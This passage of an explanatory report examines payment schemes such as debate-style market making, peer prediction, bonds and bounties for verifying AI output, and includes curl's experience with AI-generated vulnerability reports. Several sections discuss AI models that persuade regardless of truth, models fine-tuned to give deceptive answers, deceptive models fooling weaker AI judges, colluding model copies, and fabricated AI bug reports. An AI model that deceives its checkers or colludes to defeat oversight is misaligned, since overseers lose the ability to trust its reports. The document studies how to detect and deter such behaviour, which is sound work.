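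A patient informant can exploit the scheme by releasing evidence for each side in turn and collecting a payment for every reversal. *AI safety via market making* says that the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered Grace's idea and gave it up for the related reason that a liar who plans ahead would split the information into arbitrarily small pieces.

Hubinger noticed the resemblance to Grace's scheme while developing his own proposal, which trains two AI models together. The simplest version works as follows:

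1. The predictor estimates the probability that a human will consider the claim correct at the end of the process.
2. The trader writes an argument intended to move that estimate as far as possible, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate. The two models repeat these steps until the estimate stops changing or they reach a limit.
4. The human reads all the arguments and gives a final probability. Training rewards the predictor for having come close to this figure at each step, and the trader for how far each argument moved the estimate.
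5. The developer keeps the predictor and discards the trader.

If an argument would predictably change the human's mind, the predictor should adjust its estimate before the trader makes the argument. So once the estimate is stable, it should match what the human would think after hearing every argument the trader could make. The trader then earns nothing, like a checker when no errors are left. An outside checker would leave, but the developer can keep running the trader until training ends.

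The trader must be "myopic", meaning it cares only about the effect of its next argument. Otherwise it might release information slowly, as Christiano feared. Hubinger considers this requirement an advantage because he expects that detecting whether a model plans across steps at all will be easier than detecting how far ahead it plans.

The main objection is that the trader gains by persuading, whether or not its argument is true. When claims are usually correct, the trader also gains much more by raising doubts than by confirming them. Hubinger compares the trader to someone who can bet a small sum at the current price and then influence the outcome. If the price is 99 cents and an argument would lower the human's belief that the claim is correct to 10%, the trader can spend $1 on 100 "wrong" contracts that will be worth 90 cents each, for a gain of $89. If an argument would instead raise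 that belief to 99.9%, the trader would gain less than a cent by spending the $1 on "right" contracts. The trader will therefore look for something alarming to say about every claim, even though 99% of them are correct.

False alarms do no lasting harm if a later argument can refute them, because the predictor will learn to expect the refutation. But Hubinger acknowledges that the process could settle on a false answer if people find some false arguments more convincing than true ones. As a partial remedy, he suggests letting the trader expose a lie by questioning a saved copy of its earlier self and inspecting how that copy works. The estimate might also never settle, because there may always be another argument that would change the human's mind.

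### Judging each argument after hearing the rest

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate the problem with paying for immediate persuasion. Suppose a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. A seller knows a striking fact that would raise the buyer's estimate to 40%, and some context that would bring it back down to 20%. If the buyer values information by the expected improvement in their logarithmic score, the fact alone seems to be worth 0.31 points. The fact and the context together seem to be worth only 0.04, so the seller leaves out the context.

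The marginal value mechanism, a proposed solution for training AI models, delays the scoring until all the information is in. Copies of the same model take turns adding information, and after each turn the human evaluator records what they would now decide. When no copy expects to gain by adding more, the evaluator uses everything they have learned to judge how much each contribution improved the decision. Each copy receives that amount, minus the cost of its information.

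In the example, the final estimate is 20%. Measured against that, moving the estimate from 10% to 40% made the forecast worse, so the copy that gave only the striking fact loses 0.05 points. The copy that added the context gains 0.09. The first copy would have gained 0.04 by giving both the fact and the context at the start, so it now does better to be candid. Unlike Hubinger's simplest version, the mechanism also works for decisions with more than two options, such as which of several programs to install.

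Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, in equilibrium, the first copy chooses information that no later copy could profitably add to, and the later copies stay silent. The threat of a correction is enough to produce this result, but the number of turns must be open-ended, because a fixed group could collude to increase its total reward. The threat is also credible only because every copy knows what the first knows. An outside checker would have to spend $1 before finding out whether there was anything to correct.

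The mechanism can also suppress a truth that is expensive to defend. Suppose it costs little to report a real bug or to write a plausible but false rebuttal, but $100 to prove the rebuttal wrong. If avoiding the bug is worth less than $100, nobody will pay to defend the report, so the first copy won't report the bug. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the harm from such cases never exceeds some measure of the cost of defending the truth, but have not yet done so.

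The Recursive Inspection Protocol is a different design, proposed for buying information that already exists. A buyer can't judge information without seeing it, but has little reason to pay after seeing it. An earlier system, the Information Bazaar, has a language model inspect the information and pass on only what it buys. The new protocol lets that model ask the same market for help in deciding what to buy, and the models helping it can do the same.

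The protocol keeps all information bought at any stage for the final decision. Suppose someone choosing a meal can buy the facts that raw legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. Another seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer's assistant uses this fact only to decide which of the others to buy, the buyer will choose rice. If the assistant also passes it on to the buyer, the buyer can safely eat boiled legumes.

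### Why paying for agreement fails

The operator could also compare checkers with one another instead of using a final judge. Suppose Alice and Bob each give a verdict on every claim, and the operator pays each of them A whenever their verdicts match. Each can check a claim perfectly for $1. If Bob checks every claim, Alice will match him every time if she also checks, and 99% of the time if she writes "correct" without reading. Checking raises her average pay per claim by only 1% of A, so A must be at least $100 to cover the $1 she spends. Paying both of them for the batch would then cost $2 million.

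Even then, the scheme works only if Bob checks. If he writes "correct" on everything, Alice matches him every time by doing the same. Checking would cost her $1 and make her disagree with him on the 100 wrong claims. So approving everything unread is an equilibrium, however large the payment.

No payment for agreement can work when checks are imperfect. Suppose Alice and Bob both use the earlier examination that catches 90% of errors, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 97.9% of claims if both report honestly, but on 98.1% if Alice instead marks every claim "correct" without reading it. Even if she examines a claim and finds a problem, she should write "correct", because there is only a 43% chance that Bob found a problem too.

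### Paying for informative agreement

Peer prediction rewards a report for helping to predict someone else's. One version, which Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply to language models, gives Alice a score of

ln P(Bob's report | Alice's report) − ln P(Bob's report).

The first term uses the probability of Bob's report given Alice's, and the second uses the probability of Bob's report without hers. If both write "correct", Alice earns little, because Bob would probably have written that anyway. If both write "wrong", she earns a lot.

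For the imperfect examination, the operator can multiply the scores by about $46, so that an honest check earns an average of $1.

| Alice's and Bob's reports | Payment to each |
|---|---|
| Both "wrong" | $144 |
| Both "correct" | $0.37 |
| One "wrong", one "correct" | −$25 |

If Bob is honest, Alice now loses an average of 11 cents per claim when she writes "correct" without reading it. The operator pays about $2 per claim for two checks and doesn't need a resolver.

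However, these payments are right for only one error rate. If the error rate falls to 0.1% and the operator doesn't adjust the payments, a verifier who checks honestly loses about 1 cent on average, even before the cost of checking, while one who writes "correct" without reading the output earns 9 cents. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) points out that logarithmic scores also grow without limit as the chance of an error approaches zero, and that such a small chance is hard to estimate. Both problems follow from the verifier's dilemma, because good checking makes errors rare.

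Their remedy for blockchain checkers combines peer prediction with planted "flags", which serve the same purpose as planted errors. A checker reports "honest", "dishonest" or the type of flag, and the payment depends on how this compares with another checker's report, so nobody has to decide which report was right.

The operator finds suitable payments by solving a set of linear inequalities. If the other checkers are honest, someone who checks and reports truthfully must earn more than the check costs, while someone who doesn't check, or who checks and then misreports, must lose money. Zhao and colleagues prove that such payments exist for two checkers under mild conditions on what they observe, and that the same payments work for any actual error rate from zero up to some limit. In larger groups, the operator can average each checker's payments over all the others.

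An example shows why the flags help. Suppose 5% of claims carry flags and a perfect check costs $1. Two checkers each receive $1.10 when their reports match and lose $23 when they don't. Honest checkers always match and make 10 cents per claim after paying for the check. A checker who writes "correct" without reading the claim matches an honest partner at most 95% of the time and loses at least 10 cents per claim on average. The loss remains even if the AI system stops making errors.

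If both checkers mark every claim "correct" without reading it, they match on the flagged claims too, and each collects $1.10. An operator who knows which claims are flagged can catch them by checking their answers on those claims. On a blockchain with no trusted operator, the scheme has to rely on most checkers being honest.

### Settling on a later report

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that uses a better-informed report as a substitute for the truth. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market ends with a fixed probability. It pays the last few people a flat fee and everyone else according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, measured against the final one.

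Let q₀ be the previous estimate of the chance that a claim is wrong, q Alice's estimate and r the final estimate. Under a logarithmic rule with liquidity parameter b, Alice receives

b[r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))].

Suppose b is $10 and Alice's imperfect examination raises an alarm, so she moves the estimated chance of an error from 1% to 48%. If a second person examines the claim and also gets an alarm, the final estimate is almost 99% and Alice earns $38. If the second person gets no alarm, the final estimate is 8.4% and she loses $2.58. On average she makes about $15, the same as if the truth had settled the bet.

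This works because the final person adds evidence of their own. If everyone after Alice repeated her estimate, she could move the estimated chance of an error to 99% without reading the code and earn $45. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore require enough independent evidence to arrive between each scored forecast and the final one, so that nobody can gain by misleading the person whose forecast settles the market. They prove that honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, assuming that participants share a prior, take part only once and have evidence that is independent given the truth. Copies of one AI model would probably violate the last assumption.

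Unlike payment for agreement, the scoring rule pays nothing if everyone repeats the starting forecast. But the scheme needs many checks. If the market has a 10% chance of ending after each forecast, an average of ten people will check each claim. At $1 per check, the batch would cost about $100,000. If the last five people receive the flat fee, each participant has only a 59% chance of being paid by the scoring rule, so the operator must increase the scored payments to keep the incentive the same.

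Later participants have less reason to examine the output themselves, because the earlier forecasts already contain most of what they would learn. Srinivasan and colleagues don't address this problem, since participants in their model already have their evidence, without effort or expense. The scheme therefore seems better suited to questions that many people already know about than to code that nobody has read.

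### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions covering 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. One model is the source and another is the target. A third model, called the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is, both with and without seeing the source's answer. The source scores well if its answer makes the target's easier to predict, so the expert doesn't need to be given the correct answer.

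In the training experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on the verdicts of an AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

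The researchers also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from ones instructed to deceive. AI judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5–20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the model was over 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally worked better as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the source's answer, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and earns a lower score.

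The results did not change steadily with the size of the expert. In a comparison of honest and deceptive copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter expert. In one test with four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the participants were deceptive.

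An operator looking for rare errors cares more about whether the scores can identify individual wrong answers, and the evidence for that is weaker. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with the best expert, compared with 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter AI judge. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, it was −0.16. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome are often low. When they compared average scores with average accuracy by subject, the correlation rose to 0.50 overall and 0.80 in mathematics, but it was only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

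The experiments also mostly concerned models that deceived systematically. A bug that several honest models overlook is a different problem, because each model's mistaken answer would help predict the others'.

### Larger stakes and independent audits

Checkers can also influence the verdict that determines their pay, since an AI resolver that reads a checker's report might be persuaded by it. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, argues that a report should affect what the operator does with a claim but not the verdict used to pay the report's author.

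Della Penna compares the actual verdict with one from a reference procedure that the checker's report cannot directly influence. Four quantities matter:

- m is the least that a checker would lose, on average, by misreporting if the reference procedure settled the payment.
- D is the most the checker could gain from the operator's decision itself. For example, a competitor of the claimant might profit if the operator rejected the code.
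- L is the difference between the largest and smallest possible payments.
- λ is the leakage, the most by which the probability of any verdict can differ from what the reference procedure would give.

Honest reporting is the checker's best choice if

m > D + 2Lλ.

The factor of 2 appears because a distorted verdict can both reduce the payment for honesty and increase the payment for a lie. Leakage includes any fixed bias in the resolver, since a checker can profit by matching its reports to that bias.

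If the operator multiplies all payments by k, both m and L grow, but D stays the same. The condition becomes

k(m − 2Lλ) > D.

Larger stakes can therefore outweigh a checker's outside interests, but only if m is greater than 2Lλ. Suppose payments vary by up to $1, misreporting costs at least 10 cents, and the checker could gain $1 from a bad decision.

| Leakage | m − 2Lλ | Stakes needed for honesty |
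|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6¢ | More than 17 times as large |
| 4% | 2¢ | More than 50 times as large |
| 6% | −2¢ | No stakes are large enough |

In the last row, the condition fails however large the stakes are. Della Penna gives a worst case in which the profit from pandering to a biased resolver grows in proportion to the payments, so raising the payments makes the problem worse. Larger stakes may also fail to help in the other rows if the checker's outside interest grows with them.

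An operator can remove leakage by judging each checker using only other people's reports. Della Penna gives formulas for how much this helps. Suppose 11 checkers each observe a fact with 80% accuracy. If the operator pays everyone according to the group's verdict, one report rarely changes that verdict, so honesty is worth at most 2.6% of the payment range. If the operator instead compares each checker with the majority of the other ten, honesty is worth about 58%. But Della Penna's model assumes that both answers are equally likely. When 99% of claims are correct, comparing checkers with the majority rewards them for approving claims without reading them, as paying for agreement does.

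The operator can also audit cases at random. If it settles a share p of all cases by the reference procedure, leakage falls to (1 − p)λ. With 6% leakage, larger stakes can work again if the operator audits more than a sixth of cases. If it has already made the payments 50 times as large, it must audit more than a third.

The checker must not be able to predict or influence which cases the operator audits, or they will misreport only when an audit is unlikely. The operator can prevent this by committing in advance to a random draw that doesn't depend on the reports. The audits must also be independent of the ordinary resolver, since a second run of the same model would repeat its biases.

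If the reference procedure costs $30 and the ordinary resolver costs a cent, auditing a third of cases brings the average cost of a verdict to about $10. Judging all 10,000 claims this way would cost about $100,000, but it may be affordable for the few that somebody disputes.

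## False disputes and collusion

People can collect bounties without telling the operator anything useful, even when the resolver is accurate. A claimant can make an error on purpose and have a friend report it. A speculator can dispute claims without reading them and leave the resolver to find out which ones were wrong.

### Errors made to be found

If the operator pays $100 for each error found and claimants deposit nothing, a claimant can insert a bug and tell a partner where it is. The partner disputes the claim, wins the bounty and shares it. If the AI system would have made 100 errors in the batch anyway, adding 20 more earns the pair $2,000, and the operator could mistake the extra errors for bad luck.

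The operator can prevent this by making the claimant lose at least as much as the partner wins. Let D be the claimant's bond, B the bounty and F any fee for filing a dispute. The partner gets their own bond back, so each deliberate error earns the pair

B − D − F.

Without a fee, they can't profit if D is at least B. The bounty must also be at least c/ε to make checking worthwhile, so

D ≥ B ≥ c/ε.

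At a 1% error rate and a checking cost of $1, every claimant must therefore deposit at least $100 per claim. That is $1 million for the batch of 10,000, although honest claimants would expect to lose only $10,000 of it. If the operator holds each deposit for a month and the money could have earned 4% a year elsewhere, each deposit costs the claimant 33 cents. At an error rate of 0.1%, the deposit rises to $1,000 and costs the claimant $3.33, more than three times the price of a check. A shorter challenge period would reduce this cost.

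A claimant could instead post a single pool of, say, $20,000 as a bond for the whole batch. If the operator pays bounties only from the pool, the claimant and their partner can't take out more than the claimant put in. But the partner could empty the pool by reporting 200 deliberate errors, leaving no money for anyone who finds other errors. The operator would then have to hold back the remaining claims until the claimant refilled the pool.

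### Burning part of the bond

A bond equal to the bounty removes the profit from deliberate errors, but it doesn't punish a claimant whose partner wins the bounty. The claimant in the earlier example saves $2 per claim through carelessness that raises the error rate from 1% to 5%. If a partner checks the claims and reports every error first, the partner's bounties offset the forfeited bonds, and carelessness still saves $2 per claim.

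Burning means destroying part of a forfeited bond instead of paying it out, as in the multi-winner design by Lee and colleagues. They note that challenge protocols don't generally do it. If the operator pays out a share α of the bond, and the claimant's allies win a share φ of that, the claimant and allies together lose

(1 − φα)D.

With a single winner, φ could be close to 1, because a claimant who plans an error can prepare the proof before publishing the claim. The colluding pair then loses only the burned part of the bond. A careless claimant saves $200 per 100 claims but makes four extra errors, so the operator must burn at least $50 per error to deter it. This raises the bond to $150, of which $100 goes to the challenger.

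Raising the bond and burning part of it also costs honest claimants money. A claimant who can't get below a 1% error rate loses an average of $1.50 per claim instead of $1, and the extra 50 cents doesn't pay for any checking. If the operator burned a quarter of a $100 bond without raising it, the bounty would drop to $75 and checkers would leave. The operator could keep the money instead of burning it, but would then profit whenever the resolver upheld a dispute.

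Conspirators may also hope that nobody notices the error at all. Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, studies this for supply chains, where several firms might agree to file false records. If k firms gain g together when nobody catches them, and each loses a stake S with probability p, the plan is unprofitable when

S > g(1 − p)/(kp).

With a $2 gain and a 5% chance of being caught, cheating loses money on average only if the stake exceeds $38 for one firm, or $19 each for two. But these stakes are too small if one of the firms can collect the bounty for exposing the others.

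### Why outside money can be stolen

If the operator adds its own money to the claimant's bond to make a larger bounty, a colluding pair can take everything the operator adds. With a $60 bond and a $100 bounty, each deliberate error earns them $40. Burning $40 of the bond would remove this profit, but it would also cancel out the operator's contribution and return the bounty to $60.

The same applies to a subsidised market. With b at $17.86 and a starting price of 99 cents, a partner who knows about a deliberate error can earn $82 by betting against the claim, so the claimant's bond must be at least $82. Jackpots for planted errors are also outside money, and are at risk if anyone who knows where the errors are tells a checker.

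An operator can still pay for checking if its payment doesn't depend on errors. For example, it could pay the claimant an extra $1 for every claim, right or wrong. This would cover the claimant's average loss from a $100 bond that funds the bounty. A claimant and checker who colluded on a deliberate error would earn nothing extra.

### Challenges designed to lose

A publisher's partner can also protect a false claim by challenging it with a weak argument. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that publishers post bonds on their factual claims and that challengers post matching bonds. A jury hears the challenges one at a time, in random order, until one succeeds or the challenge period ends. If the publisher's partners submit many bad challenges, the period might end before the jury hears a good one.

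Sham challenges would be cheap for a publisher working with challengers, because a losing challenger's bond goes to the publisher and the jury. If the jury's share of a $100 bond were $20, each sham challenge would cost the group $20. Barbosa and colleagues suggest verified identities, a limit of one challenge per person per item, and a cap on each person's open challenges. These rules would stop a publisher from posing as several challengers, but not from recruiting friends to file challenges.

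A cap on open disputes also slows down the best checkers. If each person may have two open disputes and a ruling takes a day, someone who has found all 100 errors in a batch will need 50 days to report them.

### Disputes filed without looking

If filing a dispute costs half a cent and requires no bond, a speculator can dispute all 10,000 claims for $50 and collect $10,000 for the 100 that are wrong. The operator learns about every error, but only because the resolver has examined every claim, which costs $300,000 if a careful ruling costs $30.

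Software companies and projects have had a similar problem with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The bounties were meant to pay for hours of skilled work, but AI models then made it possible to write a convincing report in minutes, whether or not the flaw existed.

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and a lead developer, described a typical fake report in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October 2026. The report named a nonexistent function and included invented output from a crash that never happened. In *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), he wrote that junk reports had become so frequent during 2025 and early 2026 that the project ended its bounty on February 1, 2026. The project also stopped using HackerOne, a platform for handling such reports, but *curl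 security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a return from March 1. curl's current policy still rules out any payment for vulnerability reports.

Junk reports largely disappeared, but the total number of reports kept growing. By April, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15–16% described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. In May, *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) put the rate at more than one report a day, four to five times that of 2024. On October 22, *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) said that fabricated reports had been "practically gone" since spring, even though people had used AI for every one of the hundreds of reports received in recent months. Stenberg's weekly update two days later mentions a spell of about ten reports a day.

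The reports improved after the bounty ended, but AI tools were also improving over those months and probably explain much of the change. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the share of flaws AI models could find on one benchmark, CyberGym, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend. Even without a bounty, people kept sending curl reports once looking for flaws became easy.

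### More reports than anyone can act on

Correct reports can overwhelm a project too. Stenberg said in his October talk that assessing one report takes hours to days, with better reports taking longer, while fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. An operator who budgets only for bounties could therefore miss most of the cost. For example, deciding whether to pay a $100 bounty would cost $200 if the assessment took four hours at $50 an hour.

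Reports can also be right about a bug and wrong about its importance. In November 2026, curl received 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that uses AI to search open-source software for flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
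| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The fix proposed in the last report would have created the flaw it warned about. Overall, 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified what they claimed to. The second figure was lower because the maintainers had recently raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability. Challengers who had to post bonds would have borne the risk of that change, so an operator should define what counts as an error before accepting bonds.

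Anthropic has the same difficulty on a larger scale. By October, it had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the company's public ledger as of November 2. The ledger listed 4,866 flaws as reported to maintainers but not yet fixed, and 217 as fixed. Another 1,654 entries were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

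Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) gives a higher figure for the same date, with 629 of 5,087 disclosed flaws patched. The ledger may be out of date. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the critical analysis by the security company VulnCheck behind Poireault's article, notes that Anthropic updates it in infrequent batches. VulnCheck also found that more than 4,600 entries had joined the ledger since early September, so many maintainers had had little time to respond. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 reports that no person had verified to maintainers who asked for everything. Still, by either count, at least 87% of the disclosed flaws remained unpatched. More bounty money would not have helped, because there were too few people to assess and fix the flaws already found.

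### How large a challenger's bond should be

A challenger's bond can discourage bad disputes, but it also costs honest challengers money whenever they are mistaken. Suppose careful checkers use the $1 examination described earlier, which catches 90% of errors, and dispute every claim it flags. About 48% of their disputes succeed. Other people run an AI scan that costs almost nothing, and one in nine of their disputes succeeds, as with the reports to curl.

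| Bounty | Bond that stops unread disputes | Bond that stops disputes from the scan | Largest bond careful checkers will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 | $1.26 | $15.63 | $12.63 |
| $150 | $1.52 | $18.75 | $35.35 |
| $200 | $2.02 | $25.00 | $80.81 |

With a $125 bounty, a bond of a few dollars deters people who don't look at all, but any bond large enough to deter people who only scan also deters careful checkers. Raising the bounty to $150 solves this, because a bond of $20 or $30 then deters people who only scan but not careful checkers. The claimant's bond must also rise to $150, or collusion becomes profitable again.

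It may be worth paying more to keep the scan out. At $200 per assessment, the scan's disputes cost the operator $1,800 for each error they reveal, while the careful checkers' disputes cost $420. But if careful checkers are scarce, the scan may find errors that nobody else would report.

*Bonded Recourse* lets the operator make this choice by setting the challenger's bond as a fraction of the claimant's. If the challenger's bond is a tenth as large, a challenger needs to be only 9% sure instead of 50%, and disputes as unreliable as the scan's become profitable. Barbosa and colleagues require equal bonds, and the jury takes part of the loser's bond. If the jury took 20%, challengers would need to be 56% sure, and the careful checkers would never dispute anything.

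A filing fee is less selective than a bond, because challengers pay the fee even when they are right. With a $150 bounty, a fee of $16.67 is needed to stop the scan, and it costs a careful checker an average of 32 cents per claim examined. An $18.75 bond also stops the scan, but costs the checker an average of 19 cents per claim.

An operator could reduce the bond for people with a record of successful disputes. Newcomers, including specialists who know one kind of code well, would then face the highest costs. Colluders could also build a good record by planting errors and winning disputes over them. Ten fake victories would cost them only the fees if the operator burned nothing, and $500 more if it burned $50 of each forfeited bond.

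### Triage

From October 26, 2026, the curl project asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg acknowledged in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. The project also lowered the limit on open proposed code changes to two per contributor.

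The curl maintainers had already tried accepting no vulnerability reports in July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg judged that the break had gone well, with no emergencies and no effect on paying customers, but he could not yet tell whether attackers had gained an advantage. A few months later, one report was serious enough for curl to bring forward its next release. Over 90% of reports in recent years were below high severity, so a project that stops reading them will usually lose little, but it may miss a serious one.

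The operator could also accept only disputes that a program can verify. Cochinescu's system, for example, requires a challenger to show two signed records that contradict each other. It also takes a refundable deposit and limits how often each participant can submit records. In tests on a single machine, it produced no false accusations. For code, the equivalent proof would be a failing test. Requiring proof makes most bad disputes easy to reject, but it excludes challengers who can see that the code does the wrong thing and can't prove it because the specification is vague. Cochinescu acknowledges a similar gap, since a firm that lies consistently produces no contradictory records.

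### Pushing the price

In a betting market, a trader may accept a loss to mislead people who rely on the price. A competitor, for example, might bet against a correct claim so that the operator rejects the code. Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that such attempts can make prices more accurate. In their model, other traders know that someone wants to move the price but are unsure of the target price. The manipulator then acts like a noise trader, whose losses reward others for becoming informed.

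In the running example, where b is $17.86, a competitor could move a correct claim from 99 cents to 50 and lose $12.20 when the market settles. If other traders can't tell whether the competitor has found a bug, and so put the chance that the claim is correct at 50%, a perfect check is worth $12.38 on average instead of $1, so someone will probably check the claim and the price will recover.

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market* (2006). They gave some traders an extra reward for higher prices. Those traders offered more for the asset, but the others allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and prices were as accurate as in markets without manipulators. But participants received their clues free, so the experiment doesn't show that manipulation would lead anyone to pay for information.

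In a thin market, a competitor's false dispute may not attract a checker. If the liquidity parameter b is only $1, moving the price from 99 cents to 50 costs the competitor 68 cents. A check is then worth at most 69 cents, so nobody spends $1 to find out whether the competitor is right. At a price of 50 cents, b must be at least $1.44 to attract a perfect checker. The checker must also correct the price before the operator acts on it. The operator could wait a day or use an average price, but would then respond more slowly to real bugs.

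Pushing a price up is more dangerous when most claims are correct, because it looks like an honest confirmation. Suppose a claimant knows that a claim is wrong and raises its price from 99 cents to 99.9. If traders assume that someone has checked the claim, they now put the chance of an error at 0.1%, and another check is worth 14 cents instead of $1. The claimant loses $41 if the resolver later rules against the claim, but by then the purchase has discouraged others from checking. If traders know that the claimant buys its own contracts whether or not its claims are correct, they will ignore the rise, and a check will be worth $1.25.

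The operator could ban claimants from betting on their own claims, although a partner could still do it for them. The operator could also limit how much each person may spend. With a limit of $12.20 per claim, the claimant would need four accounts to push the price to 99.9 cents, so the limit works only if the operator can verify identities. The limit also reduces the average value of a perfect check from $1 to 79 cents, because a checker who finds a bug can move the price only to 50 cents. Honest checkers will stop looking for bugs unless the operator increases b.

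## How AI agents behave in these markets

The calculations so far assume that checkers respond to payments as the formulas predict. Several research groups have tested how AI agents behave in small markets. Their experiments are more informative about trading than about checking, because most gave the agents evidence for free. The money was usually imaginary too. Researchers prompted a language model to maximise a balance it could never spend, so the payment worked as an instruction rather than as income.

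### Agents that decline to trade

In *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration* (2022), Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues ran LMSR markets on whether findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. Their 1,080 traders were small programs, not language models. Each program looked at features of a paper, such as its statistics and where it was published, and bought a contract if its own valuation was above the price. The researchers trained the programs on past replications by keeping the most profitable ones and breeding variations of them.

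Programs did not trade on papers unlike anything they had seen in training. On average, only about 24 to 42 programs traded on each paper, depending on the settings. With the best settings, the market priced 36% of the papers and classified 79% of those correctly, or about 28% of all the papers. All but two of the 441 combinations of settings left more than 40% of the papers unpriced. Sarah Rajtmajer and colleagues had earlier run a market on the same data that reached 89.4% accuracy on the papers it priced, but it priced only about a third of the papers.

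A larger subsidy brought in more traders without improving the prices. When the liquidity parameter b rose from 5 to 300, the average number of programs trading rose from 24 to 42, but the five best settings all used a b of 5 or 10. Willingness to trade did not indicate knowledge either. In a test on heart disease, the programs priced almost every patient and got about a third of them wrong.

Chakravorti and colleagues then added simulated outsiders. With one outsider for every thousand trained programs, the market's score rose from 0.84 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect, if the outsiders always bought the right answer, and fell to 0.34 if they always bought the wrong one. Both kinds of outsider tended to draw more trained programs into the market by moving the price to levels at which those programs would buy.

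People had a similar effect in *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2023), in which 33 graduate students traded alongside the programs on 12 papers. On their own, the programs made no trades on five of the papers. When the students joined, the programs traded on four of those five, but the final price was on the correct side of 50 cents for only two.

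These markets opened at 50 cents, so anyone could see which papers nobody had traded on. If a market on an AI claim opens at 99 cents, a claim that every agent ignored looks almost the same as one that an agent confirmed. Agents trained on old bugs would also be most likely not to trade when a bug is of a new kind.

### Working out what other agents know

Galanis tested whether language models can learn from one another's trades. In each LMSR market, three traders bet on whether a company's profits would pass a target. The answer depended on three facts, each equally likely to be true or false. Each trader knew one or two of the facts, and together the three always knew enough to answer the question. In January 2026, 12 teams drawn from eight models traded in 1,772 of these markets, at four levels of difficulty. In April, four teams of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini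 3.1 Pro) traded in another 576.

In the table, a price is "near the truth" if it ends within 10 cents of what the contract pays.

| Level | Facts each trader knows | "Yes" requires | Median probability on the right answer, January | Near the truth, four strongest January teams | Near the truth, April teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | At least two true facts (all three are true) | About 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
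| Medium | 1 | Three true facts (one is false) | About 1 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 1 | Three true facts (all three are true) | 0.73 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 2 | Exactly two true facts (all three are true) | 0.5 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The contracts are separable at every level, so by Ostrovsky's theorem the price should always reach the truth in equilibrium. At the hardest level, reaching it takes a long chain of reasoning. Trader 1 knows facts B and C, trader 2 knows A and C, and trader 3 knows A and B.

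1. Trader 1 sees two true facts and doesn't know A, so the answer could be yes or no, and trader 1 sets the price at 50 cents. If B and C had both been false, trader 1 would have set it at zero. The others can therefore conclude that at least one of B and C is true.
2. Trader 2 leaves the price at 50 cents. If C had been false, B would have had to be true, and trader 2, who knows A, would have known the answer. So C must be true.
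3. Trader 3 knows that A and B are true and can now infer that C is true as well. Since "yes" requires exactly two true facts, trader 3 moves the price to zero.

This is a disguised version of a well-known logic puzzle about people with dirty faces. The January models could describe the puzzle when asked about it separately, but they don't seem to have recognised it in the market.

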